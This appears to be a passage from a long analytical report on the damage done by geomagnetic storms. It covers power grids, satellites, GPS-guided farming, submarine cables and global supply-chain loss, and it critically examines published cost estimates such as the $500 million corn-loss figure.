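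Currents at sites close together often varied differently. Wilkerson and colleagues compared all 1,081 possible pairs of sites and found an average correlation of about 0.3, where 1 means that two currents rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. Even for sites less than ten kilometres apart, correlations ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The magnetic disturbance was much more uniform, so the differences must come largely from the ground and the layout of the lines.

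Two facts about a site still predict its peak current fairly well:

peak GIC (amperes) ≈ 1.80λ + 16.23β − 65.20

Here λ is magnetic latitude in degrees, and β is a factor that rises with the local ground's tendency to produce strong electric fields. At 50 degrees, the formula predicts a peak of about 41 amperes where β is 1 and about 57 where β is 2. With one outlier removed, it accounts for about 60% of the variation between sites. It describes only this storm. When latitude is the only input, a handful of sites with the largest currents lie well off the trend, and those sites matter most for damage.

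The storm of November 2025 was weaker than the Gannon storm. US forecasters rated it G4, one step below the Gannon storm's top rating of G5. The USGS (2025) lists only minor disruption: a 30-minute loss of high-frequency radio across Europe, Africa and Asia, and a delayed NASA launch. A radio blackout that short is typical of a solar flare, so the magnetic storm may not have contributed to it. By April 2026, utilities had reported no equipment outages to NERC related to any 2025 storm. However, one monitor in the Midwest recorded a peak GIC among the region's three highest in both November 2025 and May 2024.

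### Satellites and aircraft

The Gannon storm of May 2024 affected low-flying satellites, of which there were far fewer during the last great storm. Geomagnetic storms heat the upper atmosphere and make it expand, which increases the drag on these satellites. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, used a standard atmospheric model to estimate that the air at 400 kilometres became up to six times as dense. One satellite they tracked went from sinking 38 metres a day to sinking 180 metres a day.

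Before the storm, about 300 of the nearly 10,000 active satellites in low orbit were adjusting their height. Afterwards thousands were, nearly half of the total. Most of these belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, whose satellites correct their orbits automatically. No comparable mass adjustment took place in October 2003.

Satellite operators avoid collisions by predicting every orbit about a week ahead. The storm made the drag unpredictable, and then thousands of satellites manoeuvred at once, so most of those predictions became useless. Parker and Linares think it was very difficult or impossible to identify possible collisions during the storm and for days afterwards.

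Losses were small. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Pre-conditioning of Intense Space Weather* (2024) examines a dozen satellites that fell out of orbit, from a fleet of several thousand. The storm also helped clear dead satellites and debris from orbit, because they sank faster and could not climb back.

The Wide Area Augmentation System, which corrects GPS errors for aviation in North America, stopped providing vertical guidance for more than 13 hours. Fiori reports that the system's extreme-storm detector had never tripped since it began operating in 2007. Pilots could still use horizontal guidance, which takes a plane down to between 400 and 600 feet above the runway, but in low cloud that may not be low enough to land. A search of Canadian aviation reports found only four cases of degraded guidance and three of lost radio contact. Canada has no general system for reporting such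 problems, so the true number could be higher.

### Where the $500 million farm loss comes from

The May 2024 storm reached the American Midwest in the middle of the corn-planting season, and many farmers stopped planting. Many planters steer by satellite navigation, with corrections that normally reduce the error to a few inches. Space.com's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* reports errors of up to 70 metres in the central states, with the worst disruption lasting about six hours.

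The $500 million in that headline comes from Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University. A few days after the storm, Griffin's *How will the GPS outage on May 10 affect US farm profitability* offered as a guide an older calculation that a farm forgoes $2,684 if it loses half a day at peak planting. By 20 June the farming press had reported the national figure. *This spring's solar storm could cost American farms $500 million* (Castillo, 2024) attributes it to Griffin and explains it as a loss of about $1 an acre. That explanation cannot be right, because US farmers planted 90.6 million acres of corn in 2024, so a loss of $500 million on corn would take about $5.50 an acre.

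Griffin later called the figure an initial, conservative assessment that presentations and popular media had gone on to repeat. The full calculation appeared in March 2025. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, estimated the loss as

acres planted per hour × hours lost × bushels lost per acre × price per bushel × farms affected

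A typical Illinois farm with a 16-row planter leaves 84.8 acres unplanted if it loses four hours. If it plants an equal area three weeks late, it loses 48.7 bushels an acre, or 4,132 bushels in all, worth $16,526 at $4 a bushel.

Nobody counted how many farms stopped or how late they finished, so Griffin and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for 12 states. Their estimates of the total loss range from $69.6 million to $1.7 billion. They estimate a loss of $565 million if the storm affected a quarter of the farms with GNSS guidance and those farms planted three weeks late with 16-row planters. Klaudt (2025) rightly calls that loss "assumed" in the university's own news release, *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*

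Other reports have been less careful. Space.com's headline credits the $500 million to a "new study", although the text attributes it to Griffin. MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) gives a loss of more than a billion. In the scenarios that Griffin and colleagues modelled, losses exceed that sum only when three-quarters of the guided farms are affected and the delay lasts three weeks. Any repost that gives the figure as $500 billion is wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the entire US corn crop was worth only $73.9 billion in 2023.

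Even $565 million may be too high. That figure assumes that planting three weeks late reduces potential yield by 24%, but another study that Griffin and colleagues cite implies a reduction of about 10%, which would lower the total to roughly $235 million. The higher figure still amounts to only about a bushel and a half per acre of US corn, less than 1% of a normal yield.

The size of the loss is uncertain, but dependence on GPS clearly contributed to it. According to MPR News, fewer than 10% of large farm machines relied on GPS in 2003. More recently, automated guidance was used on 72% of US planted acreage, according to Griffin and colleagues. As planters grew wider, manufacturers dropped the mechanical arms that used to mark the next row, and one Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her planter has no manual setting. Castillo reports that farmers who still used mechanical markers had no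 trouble.

More connections also seem to have helped some farmers. Corrections from a network of many ground stations reportedly stayed more reliable than those from a single radio tower, and receivers that could use several countries' satellites may have worked better than those limited to one system. This evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests the danger was relying on one signal with no substitute.

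### Insurance claims on ordinary days

Great storms are rare, but Earth's magnetic field fluctuates every day. In *Assessing the impact of space weather on the electric power grid*, Schrijver, Dobbins and colleagues (2014) tested whether these everyday fluctuations also do damage. They used 11,242 claims that North American businesses made to the insurer Zurich between 2000 and 2010 for faulty electrical equipment and the interruptions it caused. They ranked the days by how fast the magnetic field changed at two US observatories, then matched each active day with three quiet days from the same 27-day period so that seasons and gradual changes in the grid would affect both groups alike.

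Claims were about 20% more frequent on the 5% of days with the most magnetic activity, and about 10% more frequent on the most active third of days. Overall, about 4% of claims were associated with magnetic activity, which would mean some 500 a year across North America.

A correlation of this kind can show that more equipment fails when Earth's magnetic field is disturbed, but not which insurance claims a disturbance caused or whether geomagnetically induced currents (GICs) were responsible. Some evidence supports GICs as the cause. More than half of the claims were attributed to an electrical surge, and those claims followed magnetic activity in much the same way as disturbances in the high-voltage grid did. In a separate experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory, engineers fed GIC-like currents into old transformers and produced harmonics strong enough to reset computer power supplies.

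Other results fit it less well. GICs are usually stronger near the auroral zones, yet the excess was no larger in northern states than in southern ones. Schrijver and colleagues did not know exactly where the equipment was, which may have hidden a real difference. The statistics are also less decisive than they first appear. One test gives odds of about one in 10¹⁴ that chance explains the difference on the most active quarter of days, but the excess itself is 0.20 claims a day with an uncertainty of 0.08. The method is weakest for the days most like a great storm, because the most active 2% of days were too few for the full sample to show a statistically significant difference.

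Schrijver and colleagues also put the annual cost of all US power disturbances, whatever their cause, at $119 billion to $188 billion. They attribute a few percent of that, or several billion dollars a year, to magnetic activity, and call the estimate very rough. If it is right, ordinary magnetic activity costs more in a year than the Gannon storm cost corn farmers. Oughton and colleagues cite the study for a much-inflated figure, saying that storms could cost US businesses up to $188 billion a year.

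### Whether damage rises with dependence

| Storm | Lowest Dst | Largest known power cut | Other effects | Cost on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1921 | −825 to −900 nT | None | Fires in telephone and railway buildings | No total |
| March 1989 | −590 nT | 6 million people, nine hours | Equipment tripped across North America | C$13.2 million, network only |
| October 2003 | −383 nT | 50,000 customers, up to an hour | 47 satellites disrupted; transformers damaged in South Africa | No total |
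| May 2024 | −412 nT | None | Planting stopped; thousands of satellites moved | $70 million to $1.7 billion, corn only, modelled |
| November 2025 | Rated G4 | None | Brief radio blackout | No total |

The claim that damage rises with dependence holds for farming and partly for satellites. It fails for electricity, where storms have caused smaller power cuts since 1989 even though people rely on the grid more than ever. Records of recent storms are better, because US utilities must now report equipment outages to NERC, whereas in 1921 damage had to cause a fire before newspapers reported it. Better records should make recent storms look worse, so the improvement on the grid is probably real.

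One possible reason is that the 2024 storm was weaker. Its Dst was about 70% of the 1989 value. It reached just over 11 on Hp30, a half-hourly index of magnetic activity with no upper limit, compared with just over 13 in 1989. This probably explains a good deal, but the storm that blacked out Malmö had a slightly weaker Dst than the 2024 storm, so Dst alone does not explain why one grid fails and another holds.

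Better forecasts may have helped. On 9 May 2024, US forecasters warned that the CMEs could arrive by midday on the 10th, and they did. Olson says the early notice let operators take more precautions. But the forecasts gave operators little idea of how strong the storm would be. Parker and Linares found that when it began, predictions of the ap index, another measure of magnetic activity, were too low by 100 to 300 on a scale that stops at 400.

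The effect of operating procedures is harder to judge. Cutting the nuclear unit's output must have eased the load on its transformer, but PJM's limits changed nothing that night because the lines already had spare capacity. The storm peaked on a Friday night in May, when Americans need little heating or cooling. The same procedures might matter much more on a hot weekday afternoon, when there is less spare capacity.

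Hydro-Québec also changed its equipment after 1989. It made its protective relays less sensitive and installed capacitors in its long lines to block the nearly direct current of a GIC. These changes address the causes of the 1989 failure, so they convincingly explain Québec's better result. They explain less about grids elsewhere that never made them.

Nobody can yet say how much each of these four causes contributed, because they changed together. A fair test would compare utilities that had different equipment or procedures but faced equally strong electric fields in 2024. Almost none of those utilities had a serious failure, so there is little to compare.

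The lack of a major North American blackout in the 2024 and 2025 storms is also only weak evidence that the grid is safe, even against storms of that size. If each storm had a probability *p* of causing such a blackout, the chance that neither would do so is (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 78%. The two outcomes are therefore compatible with anything from a very safe grid to a rather dangerous one.

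There is even less evidence for a Carrington-scale storm, because no storm that strong has yet hit modern systems. The storms of 1859 and 1921 came when there was little technology to disrupt, and those since 1989 have been much weaker. Extrapolating from the weaker storms would be unsafe because a grid does not fail in proportion to the current a storm induces in it. Québec's grid was still supplying power 90 seconds before it went dark, and the absence of a blackout in 2024 does not show how close other grids came to failing.

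## Engineering estimates of the direct damage today

Engineers have no modern Carrington-scale storm to measure, so they estimate the damage with models. They start from a magnetic disturbance, calculate the currents it would drive through transformers, and judge how many transformers would stop working. The estimates range from a blackout that ends within a couple of days to one that leaves tens of millions of people without power for months.

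### Two ways for a grid to fail

A grid can shut down with its equipment intact. In a voltage collapse like Québec's in 1989, saturated transformers draw more reactive power than the grid can supply, and protective devices disconnect lines and generators. Operators then carry out a black start, in which power stations that can start without outside electricity energise the nearest lines. Operators reconnect the rest of the grid piece by piece, matching supply to demand at each step. Power returns within hours or days.

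A GIC can also destroy a transformer by heating it. A saturated core cannot contain its magnetic field, so part of the field leaks into the windings and the surrounding steel, where it drives currents that heat the metal. If a hot spot burns the insulation, the transformer cannot go back into service, and replacing it can take months.

Heating takes time. In the simplest model, a steady GIC lasting t minutes raises the temperature of a part by

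ΔT = ΔT_max × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where ΔT_max is the rise the part would eventually reach and τ is a constant that depends on its size and cooling. If τ is ten minutes, a two-minute pulse produces 18% of the full rise and a five-minute pulse 39%. The worst pulses are about that short. Hapgood, Horne and Angling (2026), in *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, published by the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council, expect the strongest spike in an extreme storm to last between one and five minutes. Lesser spikes of a minute or two would recur for hours or days. Voltage can collapse much faster than that, because the demand for reactive power rises almost as soon as the cores saturate.

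A collapse can protect the transformers. They overheat in this way only while they carry alternating voltage, so a grid that collapses early in a storm may come back undamaged. If operators keep the grid running through every spike, the transformers have longer to heat up.

### Why estimates run from days to years

In *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather*, Oughton, Skelton and colleagues describe expert opinion as split. Some experts expect a regional blackout that lasts as long as the magnetic disturbance, with normal service returning after a couple of days. Others predict widespread damage to equipment.

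The US government faced the same split in 2015, when it compared solar storms with other hazards in its Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA). For the low case, the SNRA project team used the ordinary blackout of August 2003, which the power industry had cited as a model for a grid collapse without permanent transformer damage. The team assumed that 50 million people had lost power for an average of one day. For the high case, it used an estimate of 40 million people from the insurance market Lloyd's and assumed an average outage of a month. The high case has 24 times as many person-days without electricity, even though fewer people lose power.

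The high figure comes from *Solar storm Risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), which Lloyd's wrote with scientists from the American firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research (AER). AER simulated a Carrington-scale storm and estimated the risk of an outage in each US county. AER (2014) lists six factors behind the risk: magnetic latitude, distance from the coast, ground conductivity, the voltage and length of the lines, and the construction of the transformers. The coast matters because seawater conducts far better than rock, and the abrupt change in conductivity at the shoreline can strengthen the electric field on land.

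In this scenario, 20 to 40 million Americans lose power for anywhere from 16 days to one or two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. The risk, weighted by population, is highest between Washington and New York, according to Canadian Underwriter, an insurance magazine. It is also high along the Gulf Coast and in Midwestern states such as Michigan and Wisconsin.

The highest population estimate is only twice the lowest, but the longest outage estimate, two years, is more than 40 times the shortest, 16 days. According to AER, the duration depends largely on the supply of spare transformers and of crews to install them. Most of the uncertainty in the Lloyd's estimate is therefore about logistics rather than solar activity.

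Critics doubt that so many transformers would fail. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the dispute in *Geomagnetic Storms* (2014). NERC had reported that a severe storm would probably damage only older transformers, while the engineer John Kappenman expected far more destruction. The US Department of Homeland Security had noted that Kappenman was the only source of the more extreme estimates.

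NERC's position has better support from experience. The 1989 storm blacked out Québec for only nine hours, and because the worst spikes are brief, voltage collapse is more likely than mass overheating. But NERC speaks for an industry that would have to pay for protection, and the slow failures in South Africa after 2003 show that a transformer can survive the night of a storm and still be ruined. Hapgood and colleagues expect both kinds of failure in an extreme storm. Safety systems would trip and might black out whole regions, and "a number of transformers" would suffer damage such as burnt insulation. They do not estimate how many, although that number largely determines whether recovery takes days or years.

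The milder outcome should also be more frequent. Love and colleagues estimate that storms as strong as the one in March 1989 occur about once every four solar cycles, or roughly every 43 years. Canadian Underwriter gives a similar figure of 50 years for a Québec-level storm. A storm that threatens equipment across a continent would have to be much stronger, and therefore rarer.

### What a warning could be worth in Britain

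British planners plan for a 1-in-100-year storm in which the magnetic field changes by 5,000 nT in a minute. The fastest change on record in the UK is 1,100 nT per minute, at Eskdalemuir in Scotland in March 1989, and changes above 500 nT per minute have coincided with higher risk to the British grid. Hapgood and colleagues expect the electric field in a 1-in-100-year storm to exceed 20 volts per kilometre in places. In a Carrington-scale storm, which they treat as roughly a 1-in-200-year event, the field could reach about 25 volts per kilometre, and the currents at a substation could range from tens to hundreds of amperes.

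The most intense GIC events seem to be a few hundred kilometres across at most. One could therefore cover much of Britain but only a small part of North America. A large grid is more likely to have some calm regions while others are under the most stress, although a long storm can produce further spikes anywhere along the auroral zone.

Southern England may be at more risk than Scotland. In an extreme storm the auroral currents move south, and the resulting electric field can drive current along a grid route of about 500 km from East Anglia to Cornwall. Modelling of the 1989 storm puts the largest geomagnetically induced currents in Britain at the eastern and western ends of southern England and Wales, which matches the grid company's experience at the time.

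Oughton, Hapgood and colleagues (2019), in *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure*, estimated what transformer failures in Britain would cost under different standards of forecasting. They based this on how often intense bursts of auroral current should occur and how vulnerable British transformers were to the resulting GICs. For a Carrington-sized storm with a return period of 100 years, they put the loss of GDP at up to £15.9 billion without any forecasts, £2.9 billion with the forecasting available at the time, and £0.9 billion with improved forecasting.

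A forecast saves money only if grid operators can act on it. They can call off maintenance so that more lines share the current, bring extra generators into service, and reduce the flow through already hot transformers. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tried them in a storm of that size, and the limits that PJM imposed in May 2024 made no difference. Operators also still get less than an hour's firm warning of a CME's magnetic direction. The £13 billion saving is best read as what forecasts could be worth if the precautions work as planned.

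Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to New Zealand, using seven scenarios that combine different amounts of disruption and mitigation. One of the authors works for Transpower, the national grid company. New Zealand is a useful comparison for Britain because it has an island grid at a similar magnetic latitude. Hapgood and colleagues report modelled GICs there of up to 600 amperes in a 1-in-100-year storm.

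### The latest American estimate

The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, a preprint they revised and published in *AGU Advances* in 2026. The paper connects a storm to its economic cost without relying on an assumed blackout area.

The calculation uses magnetic records of storms from 1985 to 2024. For each survey site, the model calculates the peak electric field in every storm and fits a curve to these peaks to estimate the field expected once in 100 or 250 years. The highest value anywhere in the country is about 25 volts per kilometre for the 100-year storm and 32 for the 250-year storm. The same method gives isolated peaks of about 12 for the Gannon storm of May 2024.

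The model then applies these fields to a map of 10,464 substations and 16,256 power lines. Details of the real transformers are mostly confidential, so Oughton and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with different plausible transformer types and ground connections. The probability that a transformer fails is

P = Φ[(ln I − ln θ) / β]

where I is the effective GIC in each of the line's three phases, θ is the current at which half of transformers fail, β sets how gradually the risk rises, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. They set θ at 75 amperes and varied β between 0.25 and 0.5. If β is 0.4, the chance of failure is 4% at 37.5 amperes, 50% at 75 and 96% at 150. The model lowers θ by up to 40% for old transformers, and the oldest would then have a 90% chance of failing at 75 amperes.

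When a substation fails, everyone who lives closer to it than to any other substation loses power. In the published version, a 250-year storm would cut off power to up to 5 million people and more than 135,000 businesses, according to Eos, a science magazine. The direct loss would be about $980 million a day, and the total, including losses among suppliers, would be $1.81 billion a day. A 100-year storm would cut off 3.5 million people and cost $1.22 billion a day. The latest preprint has higher figures for the 250-year storm, 5.7 million people and $2.04 billion a day. The substations most likely to fail are in Wisconsin, Minnesota and the rest of the upper Midwest, and along the north-eastern coast.

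Oughton and colleagues checked the model against GICs that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, measured during the Gannon storm. The correlation between simulated and measured currents ranged from 0.02 at the worst site to 0.70 at the best. A second test compared the model's squared errors with those from guessing each site's average current. The model's squared errors were about half as large at the best site and almost 17 times as large at the worst. The model reproduced slow variations better than brief peaks, which is helpful because slow variations cause most of the heating. But a model with errors like these cannot reliably identify which substations would fail, and the check does not establish that the national total is right.

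They describe the estimate as a lower bound because it covers only transformer heating. It leaves out voltage collapse, cascading failures in the grid and the cost of repairs. However, several of its assumptions probably make the damage from heating look worse:

- The model exposes every site to its own peak field at the same moment, which no real storm would do.
- The figure of 75 amperes comes from a NERC guideline, where it is the level at which a utility must study a transformer's heating. It is not a measured point of failure.
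- The ages come from small distribution transformers, which may be older or younger than the large ones in the model.
- Real grids can often route power around a failed transformer, so a failure need not black out its neighbourhood.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the omitted failures outweigh these exaggerations. They may well, since a single voltage collapse cut off power to 6 million people in Québec, more than the model's total for the entire United States.

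In the model, a transformer fails if it is damaged or if a protective relay disconnects it while it is still healthy. Crews might fix the relay problem the same day but wait a year for a new transformer, so Oughton and colleagues give losses only by the day. At $1.81 billion a day, a two-day outage would cost $3.6 billion and a year without repairs $660 billion, so the daily figure alone is a poor guide to the cost of the whole event.

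An early version of the preprint, from 2024, gave a much higher loss of $6 billion to more than $10 billion a day. Oughton and colleagues do not reconcile the two estimates in the main text of the later version. There, the loss is about $360 a day for each person without power, and at that rate the early figures would need some 17 to 28 million people without power. Either far fewer substations fail in the revised model or each failure costs much less. The choice of economic model could explain part of the change, because the later version assumes that a blackout mainly stops people from buying things, though it keeps a model based on lost production for comparison. The fall of at least two-thirds between versions is a better guide to the real uncertainty than the later version's range of $1.86 billion to $2.22 billion, which reflects only the inputs that the simulations varied.

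### How long a new transformer takes

The largest transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. Power Magazine notes that most of those in the United States come from abroad and are slow and difficult to transport. Estimates of replacement time range from days to years.

| What has to happen | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Install a temporary transformer | Days | Electric Power Research Institute, in Power Magazine |
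| Install a spare from elsewhere in the UK | 1 to 2 months | Hapgood and colleagues |
| Order a new transformer, 2013 estimate | At least 5 months | Lloyd's |
| Order a new transformer, common planning figure | 12 to 18 months | General industry practice |
| Order a new transformer in the 2024 market | 80 to 210 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy |

The shorter estimates assume that a suitable spare exists and the longer ones that it does not, so they conflict less than they seem to. The time to full recovery depends on how many transformers fail compared with the number of spares. Suppose that F transformers fail, S usable spares are available, and new ones start to arrive after L months at a rate of r a month. If F is larger than S, the last replacement arrives after about

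L + (F − S) / r months

In an invented example, there are 20 spare transformers, the first replacement arrives after 12 months, and five arrive each month from then on. The spares would be enough if a storm destroyed 15 transformers, but full repair would take 18 months if it destroyed 50 and 28 months if it destroyed 100. A modest disagreement about how many transformers would fail can therefore lead to a large disagreement about how long the recovery would take.

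A spare transformer helps only if its voltage and electrical design suit the site, so a country can own many spares and still lack the right one. But power usually returns long before the last damaged transformer is replaced. Operators can reroute electricity, ration it through rolling blackouts, or install a temporary transformer of the kind that the Electric Power Research Institute has studied. The upper Lloyd's estimate of one to two years is therefore more plausible as the time needed for full repair than as the length of a continuous blackout.

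Wood Mackenzie found that the average wait for a new transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024 because demand exceeded what factories could produce. After a disaster in one country, manufacturers could move emergency orders to the front of the queue, though this would delay other customers' orders. But a great solar storm can damage grids on several continents at once, and reordering the queue would help much less if Canada, the United States and northern Europe all placed emergency orders in the same month.

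Dependence on foreign factories is therefore risky, but making every transformer at home would not remove the danger, because the same storm could cut off a domestic factory's power. The main weakness is that many buyers rely on the same limited manufacturing capacity and few hold enough spares. Spares help whether the factory is at home or abroad. According to Hapgood and colleagues, Britain's National Energy System Operator now holds more spare transformers because of the risk from solar storms.

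### Satellites and their signals

*C-SWIM* (Bor, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many of about 10,650 working US satellites a 1-in-100-year particle storm would destroy. It fits an extreme-value curve to the largest 19 of 160 particle storms recorded over 27.4 years, and scales up the storm of July 2000 to match the result. It then traces which particles could reach each orbit through the weakened magnetic field, and adds the radiation dose each satellite had already absorbed.

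About 100 satellites, or 1%, had more than a 1% chance of failing. Together they are worth about $22 billion, and weighting each satellite's value by its chance of failure gives an expected loss of about $5.2 billion. Most of them fly in the upper part of low Earth orbit or in highly elliptical orbits, where they pass through the Earth's radiation belts and age faster. GPS satellites and those in geosynchronous orbit have heavier shielding and tougher components, and their risk was negligible.

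The cost of losing satellite services depends on which satellites fail:

| Satellites assumed to fail | Loss per day |
|---|---|
| Those with more than a 1 in 100 chance of failing | $70 million |
| Those with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance | $270 million |
| Those with more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | $1.3 billion |

The last row counts a satellite as lost even if its chance of failing is only slightly more than one in a million, so it is not a forecast. Under that assumption, Earth observation loses up to 95.6% of its capacity. Commercial communications lose only 0.8% to 7.4% across the three scenarios, because large constellations have many satellites that can replace one another.

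Bor and colleagues call their count of failures conservative because it includes only damage from the accumulated radiation dose. It leaves out computer upsets caused by single particles and damaging sparks caused by a build-up of charge. The 100-year storm may also be too mild. Its peak intensity ranges from about the level recorded in July 2000 to roughly twice that, whereas tree rings hold evidence of much larger particle storms in past millennia. The figure of 100 satellites is therefore better supported as an estimate of damage from accumulated dose than as a total.

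Satellites would also meet more drag. Hapgood and colleagues cite a simulation in which the density of the upper atmosphere rises by more than 1,400% in a 1-in-100-year storm, though the uncertainty is as large as the estimate. During the March 1989 storm, North American trackers lost thousands of objects and took many days to find them again.

Users can lose GPS even if every satellite survives, because the disturbed ionosphere distorts the signals on their way down. Hapgood and colleagues' worst case includes position errors of more than 100 metres and repeated losses of service, each lasting a few seconds to tens of minutes, over several days. A good local clock could keep precise time through gaps that short, but a farm planter or an aircraft that needs an accurate position has fewer options.

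### Submarine cables

Submarine cables carry most internet traffic between continents. A storm does not affect the glass that carries the light signals, but repeaters along the route must boost those signals. Stations on each shore power the repeaters through a metal conductor inside the cable, and a storm can induce a voltage along the conductor's whole length.

In a widely noticed 2021 paper, *Solar Superstorms*, the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi warned that a great storm could damage enough repeaters to cause worldwide internet outages lasting several months. Hapgood and colleagues reply that Jyothi "significantly overstated" the danger by assuming that cables would carry GICs as large as those in power grids. A cable's conductor has far more resistance than a high-voltage power line. Assuming one ohm per kilometre, 3,000 volts along a 6,000-kilometre cable would drive only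 half an ampere, compared with tens or hundreds of amperes in a transformer.

The more serious question is whether the power supply can cope with the extra voltage. Engineers design it with a margin, called the Earth Potential Allowance, for the largest voltage they expect a storm to add or subtract. In February 1958 a storm induced 2,650 volts along an older type of cable between Scotland and Newfoundland, and seven minutes later 2,100 volts in the opposite direction. Storms since then have induced 300 to 700 volts in transatlantic fibre-optic cables. Hapgood and colleagues round the 1958 figure up to 3,000 volts for their worst case.

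A team from Google measured voltages on several of the company's cables and concluded in 2022 that even a Carrington-scale storm would not damage long submarine cables. The measurements are valuable because they come from modern equipment, but Hapgood and colleagues note that the data cover only moderate magnetic activity, so the conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. They still list damaged repeaters and costly deep-sea repairs among the possible effects of an extreme storm. They add that no extreme storm occurred between 2004 and 2023, so today's operators may have little experience of one. Newer repeaters need less power, which could tempt designers to lower the operating voltage, though a realistic allowance for storms would keep the cables safe.

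Jyothi's scenario of a worldwide outage lasting months is therefore unlikely, but such a storm could damage some cables if their designers allowed for less than 3,000 volts. The cables from north-west Europe to Iceland and Canada are the most exposed because they stay at high magnetic latitudes for their whole length. Cables farther south would face weaker disturbances and could take over traffic, up to the limit of their spare capacity.

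## Economic models of how the loss spreads across borders

A blackout can stop a factory that still has electricity if its supplier loses power and cannot deliver parts, or if its main customer loses power and stops ordering. Either may be in another country. Economists usually trace such losses with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. Published estimates of the worldwide loss from a great solar storm range from $141 billion to $9.1 trillion.

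### How an input-output table works

Take an economy with two industries, each with an output of 100. Each unit of industry 2's output needs 0.2 units of industry 1's product, and each unit of industry 1's output needs 0.1 units of industry 2's. Industry 2 therefore uses 20 units of product 1 and industry 1 uses 10 units of product 2, which leaves 80 and 90 for consumers. In symbols,

y = x − Ax

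where x is the list of outputs, y is what remains for consumers, and A holds the "recipes", the amount of each product that a unit of each industry's output needs.

If a power cut reduces industry 1's output to 90 units and industry 2 still gets its 20, consumers get only 70 units of product 1. Industry 1 now needs only 9 units of product 2, which leaves 91 for consumers, one more than before. Total consumption falls by 9 units.

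The loss is much larger if the shortage falls proportionally on all buyers of product 1. Industry 2 then receives 18 units instead of 20, and with a fixed recipe it can make only 90 units. Consumption of the two products falls to 72 and 81, a total loss of 17.

| | Output of industry 1 | Output of industry 2 | Consumption of product 1 | Consumption of product 2 | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
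| Before the power cut | 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Consumers take the whole shortage | 90 | 100 | 70 | 91 | 161 |
| All buyers share the shortage | 90 | 90 | 72 | 81 | 153 |

The power cut is the same in both cases, so the difference between 9 and 17 comes entirely from how scarce inputs are shared out. An economy loses far less if it keeps supplying them to other producers than if it rations everybody equally.

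If the industries are in different countries, the example also shows how a country can seem to gain from a disaster elsewhere. When industry 1 buys less from industry 2, industry 2's country has one extra unit to consume. This is a real gain only if somebody there wants the extra unit, and otherwise industry 2 has simply lost a sale.

### A year of power shortage in an industrial region

*How severe space weather can disrupt global supply chains* (Schulte in den Bäumen, Moran and colleagues, 2014) applied this arithmetic to the whole world. Its table, based on 2011 data, covers 187 countries and 15,909 combinations of country and industry. The space weather scientist Mike Hapgood, who refereed the paper, wrote in *Interactive comment on "How severe Space Weather can disrupt global supply chains"* (2014) that he knew of no earlier attempt to go beyond counting the GDP of the blacked-out area.

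The modelled storm has the footprint that the study estimated for the March 1989 storm, a band in each hemisphere spanning about 80 degrees of longitude and 8 degrees of latitude. The study places it over the Americas, Europe or East Asia. The grid loses 10% of its electricity at the storm's centre and less farther out. The shortage lasts a year, because a replacement transformer can take that long to arrive.

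| Where the storm is centred | World loss over a year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | $2.4 trillion | 3.9% |
| Europe and Africa | $3.4 trillion | 5.6% |
| East Asia and Australia | $3.1 trillion | 5.0% |

About half of the loss falls on countries outside the area the storm strikes. When the storm mainly hits the United States, Germany runs short of American pharmaceuticals and machinery, and China runs short of American electrical equipment and aircraft. The storm hits Canada much less severely than the United States, but Canada loses a larger share of its economy because it is smaller and depends heavily on American supplies.

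Russia, Saudi Arabia and other exporters of raw materials appear to gain from the American storm, for the same reason as industry 2 in the example. The damaged economy needs less of their oil and metal, and the model treats the surplus as available for the exporters' own consumption. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues acknowledge that the surplus might go unused.

Losses spread further through trade in components than through trade in finished goods. In the model, a storm over East Asia does little harm to the United States, even though China sells far more to the United States than it buys. Those exports are mostly goods such as clothes, toys and furniture, which go straight to consumers, so losing them doesn't halt American production. A storm over the United States hurts China because Chinese factories need some American products.

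### How well those figures hold up

The size of the loss depends heavily on which industries have to cut back. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues calculated how much electricity from the damaged grids each industry needs, both directly and through its supply chain. In their model, an industry that needs more than a certain threshold must reduce its output in proportion to the input it has lost, while the others maintain their output.

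The thresholds were set by hand and are very low. For the American storm, an industry that needs $2 billion of inputs must cut back if as little as $40,000 of that is electricity from the damaged grids. (The paper gives $1,000, which is an arithmetic slip.) The threshold for the Asian storm is 50 times lower than the one for the European storm, so the three totals are not strictly comparable.

The link between the storm and the shortage is weaker still. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues chose the figure of 10% because it gave direct losses similar to those in earlier studies, so the similarity is not evidence that the figure is right. One of the earlier estimates put the cost of the 1989 storm at $13 billion. *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather* (Oughton, Skelton and colleagues, 2017) puts the net cost to Hydro-Québec at $13.2 million. The two figures may cover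 different things, but the matching digits suggest that someone mistakenly wrote "billion" instead of "million".

The 1989 storm is also evidence against the assumption, because no country lost a tenth of its electricity for a year after it. The draft paper included a figure for world production of large transformers, which affects how fast a damaged grid could recover. Hapgood called the figure "wildly implausible", and Schulte in den Bäumen (2014) offered in reply to delete it because the team could not estimate the true number.

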